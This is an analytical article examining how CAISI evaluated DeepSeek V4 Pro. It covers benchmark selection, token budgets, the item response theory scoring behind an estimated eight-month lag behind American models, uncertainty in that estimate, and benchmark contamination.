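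The drops were even larger in CAISI's older results. CAISI scored GPT-5 at 63.0 per cent in 2025, while There's An AI For That lists OpenAI's own figure as 74.9. CAISI scored DeepSeek's V3.1 at 54.8 per cent, while Codesota's *DeepSeek-V3.1* lists 66.0.

| Model | Score published elsewhere | CAISI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9 | 63.0 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 66.0 | 54.8 | 11.2 |
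| V4 Pro | 80.6 | 73.6 | 7.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 79 | about 2 |

In 2025, an American model scored as far below its developer's reported result in CAISI's tests as a Chinese model did, and both gaps were larger than V4 Pro's later gap of 7 points. CAISI may have changed its set-up between the 2025 and 2026 tests, but Opus 4.6's small gap looks like the exception, and V4 Pro's gap is no sign that DeepSeek misreported its result.

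A fault in CAISI's installation is another possible explanation, and one coincidence seems to support it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4 Pro scored 73.6 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified with reasoning switched off, 79.4 with it set to "high" and 80.6 with it set to "max". CAISI got the same 73.6 per cent at "max". However, reasoning was certainly working in CAISI's GPQA check, because V4 Pro scores only 72.9 per cent on GPQA without it.

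In agent tasks, V4 Pro is designed to keep its earlier reasoning in context as it uses tools. DeepSeek warns that this may fail with scaffolds that return command results to the model as user messages, and it recommends turning reasoning off for those. CAISI used DeepSeek's setting for preserving reasoning, so the matching scores are probably a coincidence.

The token budget is a more likely explanation. In DeepSeek's test, where the limits were generous, V4 Pro scored only 1.2 points higher at "max" than at "high". Under CAISI's budget, the longer reasoning at "max" may have used up tokens that V4 Pro needed to finish the task, and it might even have scored better at "high". CAISI could check this by repeating the test with a larger budget.

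Other evaluators' results also suggest that the budget, rather than the simple agent, explains the difference in scores. SWE-bench's creators compare models using mini-SWE-agent, which they describe as a simple ReAct loop. The updated V4 Pro 0813 scored 96.4 per cent with it, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That model is newer than the one CAISI tested, but its score shows that a model can do well with a simple agent.

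Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes much looser limits than CAISI's, allowing two million tokens of new reading and writing plus 20 million of rereading. Models almost never reach them. Scores improved significantly when Epoch raised its limits in February 2026, but it also upgraded the scaffold and the test environments at the same time, so the higher limits may not account for all of the improvement.

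CAISI's equal rules are still the better choice for measuring a lag, but DeepSeek's figure is a better guide to what V4 Pro can do when the user lets it run longer. An equal budget is biased towards models that reach an answer in fewer tokens, which is an advantage in use but isn't the same as being able to solve harder problems.

### How each side chose its benchmarks

NIST illustrates the disagreement with a two-panel chart. One panel shows benchmarks that DeepSeek selected and reported, on which V4 Pro appears roughly level with the leading American models. The other shows benchmarks from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. NIST says in the caption that CAISI committed to its overall suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results.

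Such a commitment matters because without one, anyone could run 40 benchmarks and publish only the 20 that best support the conclusion they want. DeepSeek didn't make one, and its 22 benchmarks include no hacking tests or visual puzzles, two of the areas where CAISI found V4 Pro weakest. Readers can't know what else DeepSeek tried, though there's no sign that it ran tests in those areas and hid the results, and it published many scores on which its model lost.

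CAISI's commitment protects its full table of nine benchmarks, and also the eight-month estimate if the commitment covered all the benchmarks behind it. It does not protect the chart's second panel, because CAISI chose those benchmarks because they show V4 Pro behind. On the three examples CAISI names, ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by an average of nearly 16 points. Across the seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks that are absent from DeepSeek's report, it trails by an average of only about 5 points, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four of them, FrontierScience and the three mathematics contests.

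GPT-5.5, which DeepSeek's comparison does not include, beat V4 Pro on six of the seven benchmarks and tied on the other, so a chart of all seven would still have shown V4 Pro behind the best American model. It would also have shown that V4 Pro's weaknesses are in particular kinds of task, and that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks does not explain all of V4 Pro's good results. CAISI disclosed how it chose the second panel, and the full table is on the same page, but someone who looks only at the chart will underestimate V4 Pro.

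The commitment is hard to check because CAISI doesn't say when it fixed the suite or refer to a dated plan. Four of the nine benchmarks appear in CAISI's results from December 2025, months before V4 Pro existed, so it can't have picked those in response to the model's scores. The three benchmarks with the widest gaps are not among those four. CAISI had a good reason to add harder tests, as the leading models were close to full marks on several of the old ones, and it may well have chosen the new ones before April. A published plan would have removed the doubt with little effort. CAISI was well aware of the issues, since its draft guidance from January, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has sections on selecting benchmarks and reporting results.

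The chart also can't show that DeepSeek's scores are wrong, because the two panels contain different tests. CAISI disputes only one of DeepSeek's published numbers, the SWE-Bench Verified score, and the difference in token budgets may explain most of that discrepancy.

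## How test scores became a lag of eight months

To convert percentage scores into a length of time, CAISI combined the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and then worked out when American models had reached V4 Pro's score.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory (IRT) treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. In the version that NIST describes, every model has one ability, written θ, and every task has one difficulty, written δ. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

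p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it 50 per cent of the time. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 per cent, two units to 88 and three to 95. Statisticians call this the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL, because each task has only one parameter, its difficulty.

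CAISI has to estimate both the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from a grid of results, with a row for each model and a column for each task. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 equally hard tasks in one set and 20 of 100 in a harder set. The odds of success are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing, so A's odds are 1.5 on the first set and 0.25 on the second, a sixfold difference. Model B takes only the harder set and solves half of it, so its odds there are 1. Under the 1PL model, the same sixfold difference applies to B, so its odds on the easier set should be 6, equivalent to a score of about 86 per cent.

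IRT can therefore compare models tested on different benchmarks, which a plain average can't do fairly. This matters because developers and evaluators seldom run new models on old benchmarks. The Stanford AIMS Lab describes the resulting gaps in the data as missing by design, and notes that they are informative because newer models tend to be more capable. CAISI's July report lists six older benchmarks that still count towards its capability scores: Cybench and CVE-Bench in cybersecurity, Breakpoint in software engineering, and Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU in science and general knowledge. These six and the nine in the July table make up the 15 benchmarks in that month's calculation. If CAISI used the same six in May, one of May's 16 benchmarks remains unidentified.

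PortBench doesn't fit the scheme neatly because the 1PL model is designed for results that are either a success or a failure, whereas a ported program can pass 44 per cent of its tests. CAISI hasn't explained how it handled such partial scores.

When two models have taken the same tasks, their abilities under the 1PL model depend only on how many tasks each solved, after any weighting, and not on which ones. A model that solves hard tasks and fails easy ones gets the same ability as a model with the opposite pattern and the same total. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, points out that IRT can give two equally accurate models different abilities. That happens in versions of IRT that let some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. CAISI's simpler version behaves much like a weighted average on a different scale, adjusted for missing tests.

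### What the points mean

CAISI reports ability in points and labels them "IRT-Estimated Elo", after the chess rating system, which uses the same curve. A model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. A 200-point lead multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, about 3.2, which NIST rounds to 3. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding 100 points to every model's ability and every task's difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

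| Model | Capability score, with 95% interval | Difference from V4 Pro | Odds compared with V4 Pro's | Predicted chance on a task V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | +460 | 14.1 times | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | +199 | 3.1 times | 76% |
| V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | −51 | 0.75 times | 43% |

The capability scores are CAISI's, and the other columns are calculated with the formula. For instance, GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400) = 14.1 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro's lead of 51 points over GPT-5.4 mini is slightly smaller than the combined margin of error of about 54 points, so the two models could be equally capable.

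Odds are easy to confuse with probabilities. Hong (2026), a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today, wrote that 200 extra points make a model three times more likely to solve a task. If the weaker model has a 50 per cent chance of success, tripling it is impossible, and a model 200 points stronger has a 76 per cent chance. If the weaker model has a 90 per cent chance, the stronger one has a 97 per cent chance. The probability nearly triples only on tasks that the weaker model almost always fails.

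The 14-fold advantage in odds for GPT-5.5 over V4 Pro looks far too high compared with the actual scores. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent and V4 Pro 32 per cent, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 5 times as high. The ratio is about 4.5 on PortBench, 4.4 on ARC-AGI-2, 2.3 on GPQA-Diamond and 1.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, and the two models tied on PUMaC. The ratio exceeds 14 only on OTIS-AIME, where GPT-5.5 solved every problem, which makes its odds infinite.

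Averaging explains much of the difference. If V4 Pro had a 90 per cent chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 10 per cent chance on the rest, it would score 50 per cent overall. A model with exactly 14.1 times the odds on every task would have a 99 per cent chance on the easy half and a 61 per cent chance on the hard half, so it would score 80 per cent. Odds calculated from the two totals differ by a factor of only 4. If V4 Pro's chances were instead 98 and 2 per cent, the other model would score 61 per cent and the factor would fall to 1.6. Real benchmarks mix very easy and very hard tasks, so odds calculated from their totals understate the advantage on a single task.

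CAISI also used more benchmarks than the nine in its table, and it estimated each task's difficulty from the results of every model that attempted it. The 460-point gap therefore depends partly on how widely those difficulty estimates are spread, which outsiders can't check from two models' scores.

### From points to months

The simplest way to turn a capability score into a date is to find an American model with the same score. For V4 Pro that model is GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro came out.

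This method uses only the order of the models. Rescaling the scores so that GPT-5.5 led by 600 points, or by 300, would leave V4 Pro level with GPT-5 and the lag unchanged. Doubts about the size of a point gap therefore don't necessarily apply to the eight-month figure. But the figure depends heavily on GPT-5's release date. If OpenAI had held GPT-5 back until October, the lag would have been two months shorter, with no change in what DeepSeek had achieved.

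CAISI's chart also has a straight trend line for each country. NIST reads the horizontal distance between the lines as a lead of roughly eight months, so the two methods agree. CAISI fitted the lines by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. According to the July report, CAISI used only frontier models and started with OpenAI's o1 because frontier models began to support reasoning then. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* (2026), a reader's notes on the May chart, lists nine American models from o1 to GPT-5.5 and eight Chinese ones from DeepSeek's R1 to V4 Pro.

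The lines are useful because they depend less on any one release, but they assume that progress is steady on this scale. They also use only models that set records. Lucky scores are more likely to set records, which pushes both lines up a little. This effect cancels in the lag only if it is about equal for the two countries.

The lag also depends on how fast each side's scores rose. If GPT-5 scored about 800, American models gained 460 points in the eight and a half months to GPT-5.5, or 54 a month. Measured from GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024 and scored about 100 according to the reader's notes, the gain is about 50 a month. R1 scored about 150 in January 2025, according to the same notes, so Chinese models gained 650 points in the 15 months to V4 Pro, or 43 a month. At 50 and 43 points a month, the lag would have grown from about six and a half months at R1's level to eight and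 a half at V4 Pro's.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open-weight models, read the chart as showing a widening gap. The reader's notes describe similar slopes and a roughly constant gap. The readings are too rough and cover too few models to show which is right. Hong reports that V4 Pro scored about 200 points above Kimi K2.5, the previous Chinese leader. This adds to the doubt, because a jump that large at the end of a short series can change the slope of the whole Chinese line.

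### How uncertain is the lag?

CAISI gives V4 Pro's score as 800 ± 28 points but publishes no interval for the lag. If American progress ran at a steady 50 points a month, 28 points corresponds to roughly 0.6 months. GPT-5's score also has an error, and if that error is the same size and independent of V4 Pro's, the combined margin is about 40 points, or 0.8 months.

That covers only the error in the two scores, but American models also scatter around their trend. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, scored 999, about 120 points below a straight line from GPT-5 (800) to GPT-5.5 (1260). That gap is equivalent to more than two months of progress.

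If the nine American models typically fall 70 points above or below their trend line, the line's 95 per cent margin at August 2025 would be about 55 points. That date is near the middle of the period the models cover, where the line is most certain. Combining this with V4 Pro's own margin of 28 points gives 62 points, or 1.2 months. With a typical scatter of 100 points, the combined margin would be 1.7 months. In either case, the lag would be roughly seven to ten months.

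The calculation assumes that errors are independent and progress is steady, and it uses a guess at the scatter. CAISI could improve on it with the data it has. Its July charts shade a band around each trend line, and any straight line that goes outside the band is inconsistent with the data at the 95 per cent level. The band shows the uncertainty in points, which CAISI has not converted to months.

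Even the published ±28 may be too narrow, because CAISI probably counted each task as independent evidence. About 1,000 independent tasks of mixed difficulty would produce an interval of that width, and V4 Pro's nine benchmarks contain somewhat more than that. The 1PL model requires tasks to be independent in the sense that, once an AI model's ability is known, success on one task doesn't help predict success on another.

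*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains why the condition can fail even for a model that remembers nothing from one task to the next. Two tasks may both depend on a skill that the overall ability doesn't capture. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles share a format, and capture-the-flag challenges share tools and techniques. A hundred related tasks provide less information than a hundred unrelated ones, so the true interval is wider.

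CAISI staff and their colleagues had described a similar problem in February, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The interval for the second is wider because only that measure involves uncertainty about which questions happened to be in the test. NIST's summary of the paper, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set of questions.

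Their tests on 22 models used a generalised linear mixed model, a relative of IRT that also estimates abilities and difficulties. It gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions, which they advised evaluators to disclose. The V4 Pro report, published less than three months later, doesn't specify which kind of accuracy its intervals describe.

The intervals widen when tests are missing. GPT-5.4 mini's is ±46, probably because it has no score on ARC-AGI-2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, gives Kimi K3 a wider interval than other models because its cyber score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. But these intervals take the choice of benchmarks as given, so they can't show how much V4 Pro's score would have changed if CAISI had tested different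 skills.

### Equal weight for each domain

In fitting the model, CAISI gave each of the five domains the same weight and divided that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. Without a rule like this, the largest benchmark would dominate. SWE-Bench Verified has 489 tasks, more than a third of the tasks in the nine tests apart from PortBench, while ARC-AGI-2 has 120. If the rule applies to the nine tests alone, one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle counts as much as eight SWE-Bench tasks.

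Giving the domains equal weight puts V4 Pro much further behind. A plain average of the nine scores is 72 per cent for V4 Pro and 87 for GPT-5.5, a gap of about 14 points before rounding. With equal domain weights, the averages are 63 and 83, a gap of 20 points. Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro also grows, from 5 points to 8. CAISI published none of these averages. They are calculated from its table, as are the figures below.

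| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro, in percentage points | Contribution to the 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 39 | 7.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 20% | 33 | 6.6 |
| PortBench | 10% | 34 | 3.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 7 | 0.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 6 | 0.6 |
| FrontierScience | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Three mathematics tests together | 20% | 2 on average | 0.4 |

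Brand and Lambert argue that CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 explain the large difference in capability scores, and the table supports them. With equal domain weights, the three tests carry half the weight and account for 17.8 of the 20 points, or 89 per cent of the gap. They would still account for 82 per cent in a plain average.

The exact weights could differ, because CAISI's calculation covered 16 benchmarks. If the other seven shared the weight of their domains and V4 Pro took none of them, the three tests would carry about 40 to 53 per cent of the weight behind V4 Pro's score, depending on which domain the unidentified benchmark belongs to.

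There's no neutral way to weight such different skills. A government unit concerned with national security has much more reason to care about hacking than someone choosing a model to help with calculus. Leaving out cybersecurity would reduce the weighted gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro from 20 points to 15, while leaving out mathematics would increase it to more than 24. CAISI's choice to weight five domains equally is reasonable, but other reasonable choices would give a noticeably different result.

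The weights may also help explain why V4 Pro ended up level with GPT-5, despite beating it on all four benchmarks for which CAISI has published both models' results. GPT-5 probably didn't make up the difference on ARC-AGI-2, where the best models were still near zero three months before its release. Unless CAISI retested GPT-5 and got higher scores than in 2025, GPT-5 probably made up the difference on cybersecurity, PortBench, FrontierScience or the older benchmarks. The eight-month figure is based on the match between these two models, and CAISI hasn't published the results that would explain that match.

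### One ability for every kind of task

The 1PL model gives each AI system a single ability for everything from hacking to geometry. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system with more ability therefore has a higher predicted chance of solving each task. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than V4 Pro, so under the 1PL model it should be more likely than V4 Pro to solve any task in any domain.

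The 1PL model predicts a clear lead for Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and the three mathematics contests, but V4 Pro scored slightly higher on all four, though chance could explain each lead. On FrontierScience, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent. Tripling its odds on each question, to match the model's prediction for Opus 4.6, would give a score between 80 and 90, depending on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Opus 4.6 actually scored 72. V4 Pro's overall score therefore understates its ability on short science and mathematics problems and overstates its ability on the tasks where it did badly.

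Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger study, which analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models differed by only seven correct answers, yet one was better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at logical deduction. Another two models differed by 14 correct answers. When the researchers removed the part of each score that they attributed to what the correct answer was, such as "Yes" or "No", one model rose hundreds of places in the ranking and the other fell hundreds.

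*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three broad abilities rather than one: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness and the handling of harm in context. Some benchmarks conflicted, because one rewarded refusals and another penalised needless ones. Skills such as coding and mathematics are probably more closely correlated, so a single score is easier to defend for capability than for safety.

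CAISI has partly acknowledged the problem. In July it fitted the cybersecurity results separately, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a more recent American model in that domain than it did overall. Fitting the other domains separately would give V4 Pro a lag for each domain and let readers see how much the lags differ.

### Equal discrimination

The 1PL model also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. A common alternative, the two-parameter or 2PL model, adds a discrimination value, a, for each task:

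p = σ(a(θ − δ))

With a = 1, a model one unit above a task's difficulty solves it 73 per cent of the time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* includes a task for which a is about 2.45. A model one unit above that task's difficulty would solve it 92 per cent of the time, because a small difference in ability has a large effect when a is high.

Other researchers have found that tasks vary in this way. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) rejects the 1PL model for safety tests because of this variation. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports varying discrimination on a multilingual mathematics benchmark. The most informative half of the questions chosen using the 1PL model overlapped with the half chosen using the 2PL model but was not identical to it.

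*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a 2PL model with a guessing floor, which gives even a very weak model a one-in-four chance on a question with four options. It then estimates ability only from questions that at least one of the three strongest earlier models got wrong. CAISI's statistical model has no such floor, so lucky guesses on GPQA-Diamond raise its ability estimates. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on that test and gained little from guessing, but weaker models on the trend lines may have gained more.

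CAISI chose the 1PL model for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance". It hasn't published the comparison behind the second reason, but simplicity is valuable with only 35 models. A two-parameter model would have to estimate each task's discrimination as well as its difficulty from at most 35 results, and often fewer, which is little data for a second parameter.

Switching to a 2PL model would not necessarily help V4 Pro. It would give more weight to tasks that sharply separate strong models from weak ones, and V4 Pro trails furthest on the three benchmarks where scores vary most between models. If the individual tasks in those benchmarks also separate models more sharply, V4 Pro's distance from GPT-5.5 could grow. The effect on its match with GPT-5 cannot be predicted without GPT-5's results.

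### Few models and many tasks

CAISI tested 35 models on well over a thousand tasks, whereas schools usually give a short exam to many students. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to study this situation. It took task characteristics and the spread of abilities from six benchmarks, simulated results with known true values, and checked how well four estimation tools recovered those values under three IRT models. Across 18,000 conditions, the traditional tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle the size could produce unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few AI models or when abilities were not normally distributed.

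Both conditions probably apply to CAISI's 35 models. A set chosen to follow the frontier will contain closely related models, and the models' abilities may cluster around particular releases. This doesn't show that CAISI's ranking is wrong. Using many tasks helps to estimate each model's ability precisely, and the 199-point gap between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro is much harder to reverse than the near tie between V4 Pro and GPT-5, where small changes in method could put either model slightly ahead.

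How CAISI fitted the model also matters, but CAISI hasn't described it. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) avoids joint maximum likelihood, a simple method that estimates all abilities and difficulties at once, because its estimates can stay wrong no matter how much data is added. Each model added to that paper's audit adds an unknown ability, just as each task added to CAISI's evaluation adds an unknown difficulty, which has to be estimated from at most 35 results.

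Scarce data usually stretches the scale in a 1PL model. That would exaggerate the 460-point gap, but V4 Pro would still be level with GPT-5. Also, if every model solves a task, the task's best-fitting difficulty is infinitely low. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* deals with scarce data by adding prior assumptions that keep the estimates within a sensible range. CAISI may have done the same.

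Measuring a trend over several years also requires models that took both the old and new tests, because they link the two parts of the scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines such a link at METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR tested seven models on both the old and revised versions of its measure, and the differences between models, on a logarithmic scale, were about 21 per cent larger on the revised version. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 per cent change in scale would take about 31 models tested on both versions.

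CAISI hasn't published how many models link its old and new benchmarks. If a link is weak, part of the apparent progress could come from a change in the scale, which would affect the slopes of the trend lines more than it would affect the direct match with GPT-5.

### The method paper CAISI promised

In its May report, CAISI said it planned to release a fuller account of the method "in the near future". It appears not to have done so by early December. The report on Kimi K3, which NIST last updated on 12 August, still refers readers to "prior published reports" for the details. The fullest account in those reports is a one-page appendix to July's GLM-5.2 report. It adds the definition of a frontier model, the starting point for the trend lines and the type of band around them, but leaves out the weighting rule that CAISI stated in May.

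*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by CAISI staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists the underlying problem, how to combine the results of different evaluations, as an open research question. The same list calls for honest and transparent communication of uncertainty. CAISI could publish a table of which models took which tests, along with GPT-5's score and its interval, without revealing any secret tasks. Outsiders could then recalculate V4 Pro's lag with different weights.

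## What the non-public tests add and what outsiders cannot check

Anyone can look for mistakes in a public test. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff reviewed 138 SWE-Bench Verified tasks that the company's o3 model had failed, and blamed 59.4 per cent of the failures on faulty tests. Withholding the tasks guards against contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test or finding its faults. V4 Pro did much worse on CAISI's two non-public tests than on most of the public ones, so CAISI's conclusion depends a good deal on whether those two tests are sound.

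### Which tests were non-public

NIST names two benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, as held-out and uncontaminated. CAISI describes CTF-Archive-Diamond as public in its July report, though the news site Decrypt and others counted it as a third held-out benchmark. The mistake is easy to make because CAISI developed CTF-Archive-Diamond and NIST mentions it alongside the other two as a test on which V4 Pro lags.

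CAISI chose its 285 challenges from the archive that Gupta and colleagues describe, which holds more than 650. Anyone can download the files from GitHub or attempt the challenges in a browser. The archive's page lists competitions from 2011 to 2026 but doesn't mark the challenges that CAISI chose. An outsider can therefore test V4 Pro on the same kind of challenge, but would need CAISI's list to reproduce the 32 per cent score.

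Competition organisers often post old challenges on GitHub, sometimes with solutions, and a site called CTFtime collects more solutions from participants. CTF-Archive-Diamond therefore has little protection against contamination, but V4 Pro scored lower on it than on the other eight benchmarks. If V4 Pro saw the solutions in training, they didn't help it much.

### How far contamination inflates scores

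The most direct recent evidence concerns DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four base models, which have completed only the first and largest stage of training, before the stages that turn a model into an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers, though none of these were in the input.

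The worst case was Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, which reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, together with their reference solutions. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, the model's average across the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. The base version of V4 Flash lost only 1.5 points. It reproduced 9 per cent of HumanEval and nothing from GPQA-Main, the larger set of science questions that includes GPQA-Diamond.

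This is reassuring about DeepSeek's early training, if V4 Pro's data was similar. But the method counts only word-for-word copies of a question and its answer, and it can't detect what a developer adds in later training. The same researchers also tested V4.1 Flash, a finished DeepSeek model from September, on 89 programming tasks with and without small changes to the requirements or the starting code. The changes lowered its success rate from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and that of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent. Some tasks may have become harder, but drops of that size suggest that both models had adapted to the particular tasks. The researchers ran no American models in this comparison.

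Models appear to have seen many of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified during training. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), researchers gave models a task's identifier and a few details of the problem, but no access to the code. Every model they tested showed clear signs of having seen more than 65 per cent of the tasks, and could recall specific parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18 per cent.

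American models memorise tests as well. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid one of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions and asked Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to supply it. Nobody can work out the exact wording of a wrong answer from the question, so a correct guess is strong evidence that the model has memorised it. All three models guessed right much more often on established benchmarks than on newly written questions. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic now screens its SWE-Bench results for signs of memorisation and leaves out the problems it flags.

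A lag compares models, so contamination distorts it only if it helps one side more than the other. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) examined this by comparing 47 public models' results on the original questions from four older benchmarks with their results on paraphrased versions. A model that has memorised a question should do worse when the wording changes. To check the method, they applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models did about 19 percentage points better on the original wording, after a correction for differences in difficulty.

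The two rankings of the 47 public models were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.997 and no model moving more than three places. In a simulation, contamination had to give half of the models an advantage of about 16 points before the order changed much. However, the models are from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the benchmarks are much easier than most of CAISI's. ERNIE's fall from first to last shows that newer models can differ greatly in how much they have memorised.

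CAISI's table allows a rough check on whether contamination helped V4 Pro more than GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro leads by an average of 3 points on the six public tests outside cybersecurity, and by 3 points on PortBench, which is non-public. If contamination had helped V4 Pro much more, it should have lost its lead on PortBench. The check is weak because V4 Pro's standard error on PortBench is more than 5 points, so a difference of 10 points could go unnoticed. The result still counts against the idea that V4 Pro's public scores come mostly from memorization while American models' scores reflect real ability.

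### ARC-AGI-2 is partly open to checking

ARC Prize keeps a private set of puzzles for its competition that only a few trusted parties can see. Its testing policy requires AI companies whose services receive the separate semi-private puzzles to agree not to retain them, but the foundation accepts that some may leak over time. NIST's word "uncontaminated" is therefore a little too strong for ARC-AGI-2, and NIST's page mentions the possible exposure.

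Outsiders need the foundation's agreement to run the semi-private set, but they can run a public set of 120 evaluation puzzles with the foundation's open-source testing software. The foundation considers the two sets closely matched in difficulty, and accepts a new result only if the scores on them are within 3 points of each other. Anyone with the hardware to run V4 Pro could therefore check CAISI's score of 46 per cent fairly well, although a much higher score might only mean that the model had trained on the public puzzles.

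The foundation's own score for the April version would be a better check, but ARC Prize's *Results* page goes back only to June 2026. It lists the August update, V4 Pro 0813, at 61.3 per cent. The aggregator AI Stats gives the foundation's score for Opus 4.6 as 69.2 per cent. The updated DeepSeek model thus still scored below an American model released six months earlier, which is good outside support for the wide gap CAISI found on this test.

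The foundation scored both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 about 6 points higher than CAISI did. Because the two gaps are similar, CAISI's way of averaging is a more likely cause than chance. If the same gap applies to V4 Pro, CAISI's score of 46 per cent would be about 52 per cent on the foundation's leaderboard.

Reasoning effort also affects scores. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports that an updated version of the smaller model scored 61.4 per cent at maximum effort, 56.0 at high and 46.0 at low. A fault that cut V4 Pro's reasoning short could have lowered its score by 10 points or more. There is no sign of such a fault, and CAISI ran the model at maximum effort, but outsiders can't check because CAISI hasn't published the model's answers. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes models' answers and their scores on individual puzzles for its public tests.

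### PortBench is not

NIST said in May that CAISI planned to release an in-depth description of PortBench, but CAISI appears not to have done so by early December. Its July report adds error estimates and one sentence on scoring, which defines the score as the "maximum percentage" of hidden test cases that the new program passed. "Maximum" suggests that CAISI kept the best of several results, but CAISI hasn't explained whether these came from separate attempts or from successive versions within one attempt. CAISI also hasn't published how many tools the benchmark contains, how it chose them or which languages the benchmark uses.

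The choice of tools affects whether PortBench is uncontaminated. If the tools are existing open-source programs, models may have read their source code in training, and perhaps versions already written in other languages. Secrecy would hide the choice of tools and the tests, but the programs' code would still be public. *SWE Atlas* faces a similar problem because its tasks come from public code. It compared agents' successful solutions with the original changes and found too little overlap for straightforward copying to explain the solutions. CAISI could report the same comparison for PortBench without naming the tools.

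CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, so the evaluation didn't expose either non-public test to DeepSeek. But CAISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so PortBench tasks have passed through those services. CAISI hasn't said what data-retention terms apply. There is no sign that any company trained on the tasks, but they are better protected from DeepSeek than from its American competitors.

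Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 80 per cent of the hidden tests in July, so faulty tests that no program could pass make up at most about a fifth of the total. Those tests can't account for the gap between V4 Pro's score of 44 per cent and GPT-5.5's 78.

A fault in how a model interacts with the test is harder to rule out. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to ARC-AGI-2. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that OpenAI reviewed its GPT-5.6 Sol model's attempts after a poor result and found that the test software was discarding the model's private reasoning after every move. ARC Prize later reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved the model's reasoning, even though the second run used a lower effort setting.

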